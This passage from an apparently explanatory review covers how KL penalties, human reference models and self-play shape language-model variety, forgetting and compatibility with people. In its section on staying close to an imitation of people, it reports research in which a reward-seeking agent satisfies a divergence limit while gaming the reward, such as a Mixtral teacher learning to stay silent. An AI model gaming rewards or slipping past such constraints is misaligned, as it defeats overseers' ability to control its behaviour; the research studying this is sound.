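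The forward divergence becomes infinite if the model drops curtains completely, but it rises slowly before that and is only about 0.18 when curtains have become 100 times rarer. *TMPO* (2026), which concerns image generators, adds that a forward divergence of δ limits the change in any answer's probability to the square root of δ/2. For δ = 0.01, the limit is seven percentage points, which is more than the entire share of curtains. The same limit holds for the reverse divergence, so it is no reason to prefer the forward one.

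GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best model under a forward penalty. Each answer's probability is

β · ref(y) / (Λ − reward(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. A lower reward now reduces an answer's probability much more gently than the exponential does. The table compares the share of curtains under the two penalties.

| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
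|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | less than 1 in 10^300 | 0.007% |

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference, and less on the direction of the penalty. Their formula partly supports this. Both penalties keep equally rewarded answers in their reference proportions, and both let one answer dominate when β is small. But when rewards differ, the forward penalty preserves far more of the tail.

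That can be a disadvantage when the tail consists of mistakes. Suppose the 5% of answers about curtains had instead claimed that opening the windows saves gas, and the judge gave that claim a weight of 0.01. With β = 0.25, the forward penalty would leave the claim in 0.2% of answers, and the reverse penalty would leave it in less than one in 20 billion. A developer may therefore prefer the reverse penalty for correcting human errors if the judge is reliable, and the forward penalty for protecting useful answers that the judge underrates.

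Experiments conflict on whether the forward or reverse penalty works better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse penalty worked better when a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept the answers more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports a clear advantage for the forward penalty. However, its reference was a modified version of the current model's probabilities, and the forward penalty discouraged the model only from discarding plausible tokens. Neither comparison used a reference trained on human answers.

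*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected other divergences as a way to stop models from losing solutions they could previously find in several attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, may estimate the forward divergence rather than the reverse divergence its designers intended, so some developers may already be using a different divergence without realizing it.

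### Adding human text to the objective

A developer can also apply the forward penalty without a reference model. As in supervised fine-tuning, rewarding the model for assigning high probability to human text has the same effect as penalising D(human‖model):

average reward − β · D(model‖ref) + γ · average log model(human text)

OpenAI used such a term in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Lambert explains that the human text was a sample of pretraining documents, and that OpenAI added the term to reverse a decline in the model's scores on public language tests. OpenAI was not trying to keep the answers varied.

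If the human text consisted of answers to the heating question, with γ = 0.25 and no other penalty, curtains would settle at 1.4%, as in the forward column above. This protection comes directly from the human text, so it isn't weakened if the reference model has lost the curtains. But the term protects only the approaches that appear in the sample, and it also protects the sample's mistakes.

Lambert names no model from 2025 or 2026 that still uses a likelihood term on pretraining text. He writes that most implementations rely on a KL penalty, while other restraints often appear in one model and disappear from the next. One variant of DPO adds the log-probability of the preferred answer, divided by its length. That would be a likelihood term on human text only if people had written the preferred answers.

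### Penalties in self-play

SPIN, the self-play method that always prefers the dataset's answer, already penalises distance from a reference, but the reference is the model from the previous round. It moves with every update, so many small steps can take the model far from where it began. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, added a penalty for leaving the starting model. They show that the two penalties together act as one, with the reference

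ref(y) ∝ previous(y)^α · start(y)^(1 − α)

With α = 1 this is ordinary SPIN, and with α = 0 the reference stays fixed at the starting model.

The tests used Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. When α was below 0.8, the model stayed so close to its starting point that its benchmark scores barely improved, so the reported results are only for 0.95. On MT-Bench, the added penalty seemed to help most in the humanities and in science and technology. The source of the rejected answers also mattered. The average over six other benchmarks rose from 46.65 to 47.60 over three rounds when those answers came from the two previous models, but stayed near 46.7 when they came only from the latest one.

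The added penalty does little to fix SPIN's main problem with weak demonstrations, because the human answers are still the target and the penalty only holds the model a little closer to where it started. In the earlier coding example, people are right 20% of the time and the starting model 60%. With λ = 1 and α = 0.95, repeated ideal updates settle at about 21% correct, compared with 20% for ordinary SPIN. Lowering α to 0.5 raises this to only 31%.

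Wang and colleagues instead removed the reference from the loss in T-SPIN, the version of SPIN that adds a comparison with the initial model's answers. They objected that SPIN rewards an increase in an answer's probability relative to the previous model, whereas the model generates answers according to their absolute probability. After one round of further SPIN training, the dataset's answer had a higher reward but a lower probability than the model's own answer in nearly half of the examples.

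T-SPIN replaces the reference with an entropy term, which favours spreading probability over many answers. Its average score on ten benchmarks rose in every round, from 39.75 to 43.47, while SPIN peaked at 41.14 in the third of five rounds and then declined. A version of T-SPIN that kept the reference did worse throughout.

These results show that a reference can hinder self-play, but they provide little evidence about a human reference. The reference that Wang and colleagues removed was the previous model, the preferred answers came from UltraChat, and the benchmarks did not measure variety. An entropy term also is not tied to what people write, since it rewards spreading probability over nonsense as much as over good advice.

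### Why one answer tends to dominate

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimal solution to the penalised objective often has little variety. If two answers have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, a commonly used penalty weight (β) of 0.001 makes the better one e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely, so even a perfect training method would produce almost no variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that common outcomes earn less.

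Developers could use a larger β. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, this preserved more of the good answers but also left more probability on bad ones. The penalty therefore reduces the gains from training, and how strong a developer can make it depends on how bad the reference's other answers are.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested equal rewards by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either number. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training. The optimum would have kept the original proportions, so the formula alone can't explain complete collapse, especially in the runs that settled on 2. The training process must have narrowed the answers further.

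Their remedy, MARA, changes the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. It gives the less familiar ones a bonus that exactly offsets their lower reference probability:

new reward(y) = reward(z) + β · log[ref(z) / ref(y)]

Here z is a good answer that the reference often gives. If insulation and curtains both passed the threshold, they would become equally common. On creative questions, a chat model gave an average of 4.0 distinct kinds of answer before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary training and 4.1 to 4.6 with MARA. Variety measured by embeddings still fell below its starting level. MARA also can't make curtains more common if the judge scores them below the threshold, or if the model never writes about them during training.

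*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base model finds a best answer within about six attempts on average. Basic reinforcement learning then makes the best answer exponentially rarer for a time, even as the average reward rises. A fixed penalty weak enough to allow a nearly perfect final model is too weak to prevent this temporary decline.

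Huang and colleagues recommend using a strong penalty and regularly replacing the reference with the latest model. Their guarantees concern the highest-scoring answers, and replacing the reference removes the fixed link to human text. As in the selection loop, ten ideal rounds with β = 1 and a new reference each time would reduce curtains to 0.007%.

*SAGE* acknowledges that the penalty can concentrate learning on the approaches a model already uses most, but warns that without one the model may exploit flaws in the reward. It therefore keeps the penalty but reshapes the reference during training, using signals such as the model's uncertainty.

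The penalty may also do less to preserve old skills than it seems to. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning mainly because the model trains on its own recent answers, not because of the penalty. Lambert describes a related study in which forgetting closely tracked D(original‖trained), measured on the new task. Models that stayed closer to the original kept more of its skills, but training on their own answers was enough to keep them close.

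### Staying close to an imitation of people

A human reference only approximates the people whose answers it was trained on. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why a model can stay close to the reference without staying close to those people.

Suppose people never answer a question with silence, but a reference model trained on their answers gives silence a probability of 1%. The reference model's error is small, with D(human‖reference) at about 0.01. A second model that also stays silent 1% of the time has zero divergence from the reference. Yet D(second model‖human) is infinite, because the second model gives silence a nonzero probability and people never stay silent.

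The gap matters most in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every program that could have produced the human behaviour so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Each program that predicts the people well has a counterpart that acts identically until some new event and then pursues reward by any means. Both fit all past observations equally well. If the counterpart needs 20 more bits of code, the imitator must give it at least 2^−20 times the weight of the original.

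A reward-seeking agent can therefore switch to that behaviour and add about 20 bits of divergence in total, however long the behaviour continues. More human data makes simple new events harder to find, but only extremely slowly. A penalty strict enough to prevent the switch would also leave little room for useful learning.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral without further training was both the reference and the student. Instead of using the usual penalty, they capped the total KL divergence per conversation at 10 or 20 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

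The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing because its silence made an empty reply from the student likely. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's teaching better than the agent's in 85% of comparisons when the divergence limit was 10 nats, and in 89% when it was 20.

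A divergence of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the reference would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from Mixtral. Keeping the same limit in longer conversations did not make the silences less frequent. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation as well as the average per token.

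The theory concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run, and the authors acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm every step of the theory. Silence was simple, but not because it earned a high reward. The experiment also included only a few training runs, but it shows how a model can meet a strict limit on average while settling into behaviour that people would avoid.

Cohen and colleagues do not recommend abandoning KL divergence, since some other measures of distance offer even less protection. They propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people being imitated gives it. Any leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. With high probability, an agent close to this reference is at least as close to those people as it is to the reference. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

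Such a reference would also tend to exclude rare but useful answers. If three plausible models of human advice gave curtains probabilities of 5%, 4% and zero, the cautious reference would never suggest them. It would protect against behaviour that people might avoid, but it would lose some of the variety that human answers were supposed to preserve.

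## Why stay close to human behaviour when the model performs better?

Human text also records how people write and act, and a model that stays close to it may be easier for people to deal with. Researchers have measured this benefit best in driving and games, where failures are easy to count.

### Conventions that work only among copies

In self-play, an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, suitable algorithms with enough computing power can use self-play alone to find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

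Tasks that require cooperation have no such guarantee. Two cars that meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. An agent rewarded for avoiding crashes does equally well either way, so the reward gives it no reason to choose the side that people use.

A penalty for deviating from a human reference can lead an agent trained against copies of itself to adopt the human convention. In an invented example, an imitation of human drivers keeps right only 70% of the time. The agent earns one point when it chooses the same side as the other car, which is driven by a copy, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. If the copies start by choosing each side half the time, both sides earn the same, so the best response under the penalty is to keep right 70% of the time, as the reference does. Once the copies also keep right 70% of the time, keeping right earns more, and the best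 response rises to 99.2%. Updating the copies again raises it to 99.998%.

The agent becomes far more consistent than the imitation because the reference only has to break the tie. But if the copies had started by keeping left 60% of the time, they would have settled on the left despite the penalty.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cars on real roads face many choices of this kind. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human driving a useful reference needs. The researchers used nine-second traffic scenes from a public Waymo dataset. They first trained a small network to imitate the expert who drove the recording car. They then froze this network and trained a new agent from scratch by self-play, for about 63 years of simulated driving.

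The agent earned one point for reaching its destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road. The penalty was the forward KL divergence, D(imitator‖agent).

In the main test, the agent controlled one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as at fault if the agent's car drove into a vehicle in front of it. The table also includes SMART, a model that learned by imitation alone.

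| Human data | Method | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with penalty | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with penalty | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | Self-play with penalty | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with penalty | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 30 minutes | Imitation | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
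| 52 days | Imitation | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate from training by imitation on 52 days of data. Ten minutes also reduced at-fault collisions, but total collisions rose because those that were not the agent's fault increased from 0.6% to 2.5%. This may be because agents with the penalty drove more slowly, and a replayed car can't brake for a vehicle in its way. The human data also roughly doubled how often the agent left the road.

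The agent without human data reached its destination in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for agents with the penalty. It cut in more often, left smaller gaps, and had more dangerous at-fault collisions. In 23.3% of those collisions, the car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for an agent with the penalty.

The advantage was less clear in the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed. The agent trained with 30 minutes of human data had at-fault collisions in 2.6% of runs, compared with 4.9% for the agent trained without human data and 2.7% for an imitation agent trained on 52 days of it. When the other cars reacted according to simple rules, the agent with 30 minutes of data completed 89.0% of these scenes without incident, no better than the 89.3% without human data. None of the tests included live drivers.

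Self-play can produce acceptable driving without human data. Cornelisse and colleagues describe an earlier system, GIGAFLOW, that learned to drive cautiously and naturally this way, but its developers had to tune nine reward terms. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a large model of human driving as the reference.

### How a weak imitator can improve a stronger agent

The 30-minute imitator drove poorly on its own, completing only 37% of the scenes with replayed traffic without colliding or leaving the road. Small mistakes add up over a trip. An imitator that chooses soundly in 99 steps out of 100 but makes a fatal mistake in the other would survive 90 steps only about 40% of the time.

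The penalty compares the agent with the imitator one step at a time, in situations the agent itself reaches. The reward can outweigh the penalty when copying the imitator would cause a crash. When several speeds or gaps are safe, the reward differs little between them, so the imitator's habits have more influence. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know exactly how training corrects the imitator's mistakes.

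However, this imitator was weak mainly because it had seen so little driving, and the people it copied were experts. Weak demonstrations are a different problem, because if human answers contain false claims about heating, an imitator trained on more of them will reproduce those claims more faithfully. The experiment therefore supports using a small amount of good human data, but it doesn't test human data worse than the agent's own behaviour.

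### Diplomacy against people

Some evidence comes from playing the board game Diplomacy against live opponents. Seven players move units around a map of Europe, revealing their moves simultaneously, and a unit can support another player's move. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, DORA and agents based on human data had each learned to play well with their own kind. One DORA agent among six agents based on human data did no better than average, and one agent based on human data lost by a wide margin among six copies of DORA.

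In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) penalized an agent, as it planned its moves, for departing from a model that imitated human players. A mild penalty raised both the agent's score and its accuracy in predicting human moves by about 5% to 6%, compared with the same kind of planning without a penalty. With a stronger penalty, the agent scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation model and predicted human moves about as well. The researchers tested the agents against other programs and on recorded human games, but not against people.

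Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, applied the penalty during self-play as well. They held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one agent and six humans in each game. An average player would score about 14%.

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
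| Diplodocus-High | Penalty during self-play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty during self-play, weaker for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The agents' scores had standard errors of three to four points, so Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best humans. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

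One agent first learned from human games and then trained by self-play, without a penalty for departing from human play. It scored 15% against a mixed group of programs, close to DORA's 13% and far below the 28% to 29% of the Diplodocus agents. Its moves also became less like people's as training continued. Human demonstrations used only at the start of a language model's training might lose their influence in the same way during long reinforcement learning.

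Diplodocus assumed that other players would stay fairly close to human habits, but for most of its own moves it applied only a very weak penalty for departing from those habits. Human data was therefore useful partly for predicting how others would act.

A later agent, Cicero, also negotiated in writing, using a language model trained on messages from human games. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero's average score over 40 online games was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. But in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, and concluded that it won through strategy while its communication remained limited. An agent's success in games with people therefore does not prove that it communicates well.

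### When agents stop using words as people do

Language can drift away from human use when the reward depends only on completing a task. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), one agent translated French image captions into English and a second translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations, but the reward in later training depended only on the German. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

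| Training in the game | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for likely English | 21.6 to 25.1 | 26.9 to 27.7 |
| The same, with a further reward for matching the image | 23.7 to 26.2 | 27.8 to 28.1 |

Letting the first agent change its English added only about two points to the German score but made its English much worse. Rewarding the agent for likely English recovered most of the lost quality and also improved the German, so keeping the language human-like did not hurt task performance.

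The researchers added the images because fluent English can still have the wrong meaning. In their illustration, an agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" could send a sentence about democracy if its partner had learned what that sentence meant. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes a subtler case called pragmatic drift, which a measure of fluency would not detect. In pragmatic drift, a listener trained with the speaker understands a message that a human listener misreads.

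Some remedies need no additional human text. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) proves that training on many tasks can eliminate changes of meaning in a simple signalling game. In a strategy game, such training reduced these changes by about a third.

### Language models and their readers

Modern language models start with much more human language than those translators did, and may drift less. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5 negotiate with a copy of itself over how to divide books, hats and balls. After each round of 500 games, they fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. They gave it no human examples of the game, yet in the cooperative version its average score with people rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6.

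The model still worked better with a copy of itself than with a person. After ten rounds, two copies reached agreement in 91% of cooperative games, while the model and a person did so in 64%. Two copies reached a deal that could not be improved for one player without hurting the other in 90% of games, compared with 38% for the model and a person. Human error explains part of the difference in agreement.

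Liao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on example games before self-play, in a version where players kept their own points. The model scored 4.8 with people after fine-tuning on 300 human games and 4.2 after fine-tuning on games by GPT-4. After two rounds of self-play, the scores rose to 5.7 and 5.8 respectively, so the stronger model's examples were eventually as useful as human ones, at least for this game. None of these runs included a penalty for moving away from a human reference.

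A model can do very well without human examples of how to reach a result when only the result counts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next version, the developers added thousands of readable starting examples and a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. That reward slightly reduced performance, but they accepted this for the sake of readability.

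A human reference is therefore most likely to help when someone has to understand, check or work with a model's answer. A model trained for a long time against a model judge may learn jargon or abbreviations that the judge accepts but a tenant with a high heating bill can't follow. The comparison with the translators is loose, because a fixed judge can't develop a private language with the writer. Human habits matter much less for a proof that only a computer will check, unless another mathematician has to learn from it.

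None of these experiments trained a language model with a penalty for straying from weaker human answers and then measured how well people could use its output. Researchers would need to compare that model with one kept close to a stronger model's answers, because those answers may already follow the conventions readers expect.

Making a model compatible with people can also conflict with preserving the variety in their behaviour. A driver benefits from knowing what most people do, and half an hour of recordings can be enough to show those common habits. But those recordings covered only 200 scenes, so they probably missed most rare habits. A small set of human recordings may therefore make a model easier to work with while preserving little of the rarer behaviour.

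## What do weaker human answers cost, and can variety be kept without them?

The most direct drawback of training on weaker answers is that the model learns to give them. Quality can fall even when the human answers are no worse than the model's own, as it did for the essay comments in Tan and colleagues' experiment. How much quality is lost depends on how the developer uses the human answers in training.

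### The same answers in five roles

In the earlier coding example, 20% of the human answers and 60% of the model's answers are correct. If a developer pairs them at random and always marks the human answer as preferred, 48% of the pairs reward a wrong answer over a right one, and only 8% do the opposite. Training on these pairs does more harm than ordinary fine-tuning because it also makes the model's answers less likely, including the correct ones.

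The table gives the share of correct answers after ideal training.

| Role of the human answers | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Always preferred to the model's own | 60% | 20% |
| A tenth of the fine-tuning data | 60% | 56% |
| A tenth, labelled as human-written | 60% | 60% |
| Reference for reinforcement learning | 98.8% | 93.2% |
| Test set only | 60% | 60% |

In the third row, the model learns to write both kinds of answer, and the developer always asks for the model-written kind. This avoids the human mistakes but hides the human variety unless the developer sometimes asks for the other kind. The fourth row assumes a judge that gives correct programs a reward of 1 and wrong programs a reward of 0, with a penalty weight β of 0.25. The comparison uses the model itself as the reference. A less reliable judge would correct fewer of the mistakes that the human reference introduces.

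Training a model to prefer the dataset's answers can work well when those answers are good. Wang and colleagues report that T-SPIN scored 42.56 on average after training on 50,000 annotated answers, while supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 reached 42.01. For cases where the model has become better than the dataset's answers, Chen and colleagues suggest exploring a target that changes during training.

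### Forgetting

Training on human answers can also damage unrelated skills. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, compared human solutions to programming problems with solutions by Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model being trained. They sampled many solutions per problem from the model and kept those that agreed with the human ones. The table shows the perplexity of each kind of text under the model before training, and the relative change in the model's scores after training.

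| Training answers | Perplexity | Programming | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 4.83 | −2.2% | −34.7% |
| Human solutions, reworded by the model | 1.69 | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Human solutions, surprising tokens ignored | – | +3.2% | −0.2% |
| The model's own solutions | 1.16 | +1.6% | +3.1% |

The human solutions were the standard of correctness, so mistakes in them probably did not cause the damage. Training on human solutions to competition mathematics problems even lowered the model's mathematics score by 17.8%, while training on its own solutions raised it by 9.6%.

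In the third row, training skipped every token with a perplexity above 2.5, which means the model gave it a probability below 40%. This excluded about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens and prevented nearly all of the forgetting. But it may also skip the word "curtains" in a human answer about heating.

Training on short answers can do similar damage. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three assistant models new facts from technical and biomedical documents, using answers of about 30 tokens, while the models' usual answers averaged about 340. After training, scores on four tests that required written answers fell by 35 points on average, but scores barely changed on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which was scored by the probability of each option. The models had mostly lost the habits of an assistant rather than their knowledge. For example, when asked for a letter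 encouraging a friend to vote, one model replied with a single sentence.

The short answers in that experiment were not presented as human writing, but human answers can be short too, as they were in Schaffelder and Gatt's dataset.

Text from another model can also cause forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, training a model on a larger Llama model's answers to instruction-following prompts damaged its other skills more than training it on its own answers. Even its own answers caused forgetting if it wrote them all before training, but writing new ones at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting. Wu and colleagues found little or no forgetting with answers written in advance, perhaps partly because they trained only a small set of added weights.

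A more general explanation is how far training moves the model from its starting point. In *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), forgetting also increased with this distance. Human text is often further from what a tuned model would write, so learning it tends to require a larger change. Replacing human answers with answers from another company's model may reduce this effect without removing it.

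Two methods use human answers without making the model imitate their wording. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), the model rewrites each reference answer in its own words, then trains on the rewritten answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), one copy of the model is given a demonstration in its prompt and acts as the teacher. A second copy answers without the demonstration, and training moves its output probabilities towards the teacher's.

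Shi and colleagues tested methods of these two kinds. The average decline on five general tests shrank from 28.1 points to 11.5 with the first and 14.2 with the second, but the models also learned somewhat fewer of the new facts. Both methods could pass on the advice about curtains without the clumsy sentences around it, but neither guarantees this, because a model that rewrites an answer may leave out the unusual part.

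Shi and colleagues' own method trains the model on the new answers unchanged, but adds a penalty to help preserve its old behaviour. The model first answers 9,600 general instructions, and during training the penalty keeps its token probabilities on those saved answers close to the original model's. This reduced the average decline to 2.4 points. In a simpler version that imitated saved text without matching probabilities, the decline was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with the instruction dataset's answers.

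Preventing forgetting does not seem to require human text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a small assistant model that learned to write code for designing hardware. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, and it worked equally well on public pretraining text and on text the model had generated.

### Finding text that people really wrote

A developer who wants human answers also has to make sure that people wrote them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers used language models for a summarisation task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at about 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that figure. The answers written with a model's help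 were good but similar to one another.

This contamination removes much of the variety the developer is paying for. If models write 300 of 1,000 purchased answers and never mention the heating grant, the chance that no answer mentions it rises from 37% to 50%.

Model-written answers still turn up in crowdsourced data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed model-written ones. The true figure may be higher, since the most experienced researchers reported them more often. Six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without marking them. Nine people admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

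*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several paid specialists lost their contracting jobs for using AI to do the work. According to an internal document, the people who check contractors' work should not use AI detectors, because "they are not reliable", and should judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose, so even labels made by humans may not reflect their real judgement.

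Collecting text from the web has similar problems. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), Pew Research Center ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The second figure covers only pages with a publication date. According to Pew's methodology, 10% to 15% of pages have one, and they are not a random sample of the web.

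In early 2026 the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. In early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, it had flagged about 1% of .com pages and roughly half a percent of .edu and .gov pages. Most of those early cases were probably false alarms, so the 2026 figures for .edu and .gov pages are weak evidence of how much AI text those pages contain.

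*SynthSentry* (September 2026) scores a whole collection of text instead of single documents. It measures word variety, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much several small models' estimates of the text's predictability differ. It then calculates how far the collection is from a sample of text known to be human.

It flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical collections with a simple threshold meant to flag 5%. A better way of setting the threshold reduced this to 4.4%, but most of the test documents came from templates, and the models that wrote the synthetic text had at most 135 million parameters.

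Removing suspicious text can also remove what the developer wants to keep. In a small test of *SynthSentry*, eight documents stated facts that a model had to learn. Deleting the most suspicious three-quarters of the collection also deleted two or three of these documents, and the model recalled fewer facts. Filtering showed no benefit in this test, because the model had learned the facts even with the synthetic text included.

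A developer who needs human text only as a test set can avoid most of these problems by using a small, old collection. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) used 2,650 stories that people posted on Reddit before language models became common, 50 for each of 53 prompts. One of its measures was recall, the share of human stories that lie close to at least one model story in a space of sentence embeddings. Recall fell when base models became assistants.

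Such a test can reveal a loss of human variety without teaching the model any human mistakes. But it cannot restore that variety by itself, and it becomes less informative if models have trained on the same stories, as Peeperkorn and colleagues suspect they may have.

### Rewarding answers that differ

Earlier sections described three ways to add variety that need few or no new human answers: using several teacher models, editing single tokens and selecting with more than one judge. Another option is to reward variety directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, had a model write eight answers to each prompt and used a trained classifier to group those with the same meaning. They then set

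new reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ in meaning

Suppose six of the eight answers recommend insulation and score 0.8 for quality, one recommends curtains and scores 0.6, and one recommends opening the windows and scores 0.1. Each insulation answer differs from two of the other seven, so its reward falls to about 0.23. The curtain answer keeps its 0.6 and now has the highest reward. The window answer keeps its 0.1 and has the lowest, because when the two scores are multiplied, being different can't make up for very low quality.

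| Llama model and training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| 8B, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| 8B, quality × variety | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| 70B, before | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| 70B, quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| 70B, quality × variety | 4.26 | 80.4% |

These results suggest that developers need not accept lower scores to keep variety, although the judge was a language model. However, nothing in the reward favours the kinds of answer that people give. When a user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and no explanation, the larger model answered "Amazon" four times before training. After training, it named three different shops across four answers, but explained each choice at length.

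Like selection, the method can reward only answers the model already writes. The model's ability to suggest curtains still comes from its earlier training, much of it on human text.

### Asking for different strategies

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) makes rare approaches more likely to appear by asking the model to list several strategies for a problem, or to draw a tree of the decisions involved and pick different paths through it. The model then writes a full solution for each strategy and trains on the solutions without the instruction that prompted them.

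They tested this on programming problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table gives average results on two benchmarks that they did not use for training.

| Training solutions | Solved within 8 attempts | Solved within 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct ones from 64 ordinary samples per problem | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Correct ones from 4 listed strategies per problem | 7.6% | 17.5% |
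| Only incorrect ones from 4 listed strategies per problem | 5.4% | 14.8% |

The last row supports one part of the case for weak demonstrations. The model learned more from wrong solutions with varied strategies than from correct solutions with its usual ones. The wrong solutions also helped it more than ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher. But the model wrote the wrong solutions itself, in familiar wording, so training on them was probably less likely to cause forgetting than training on human answers would be.

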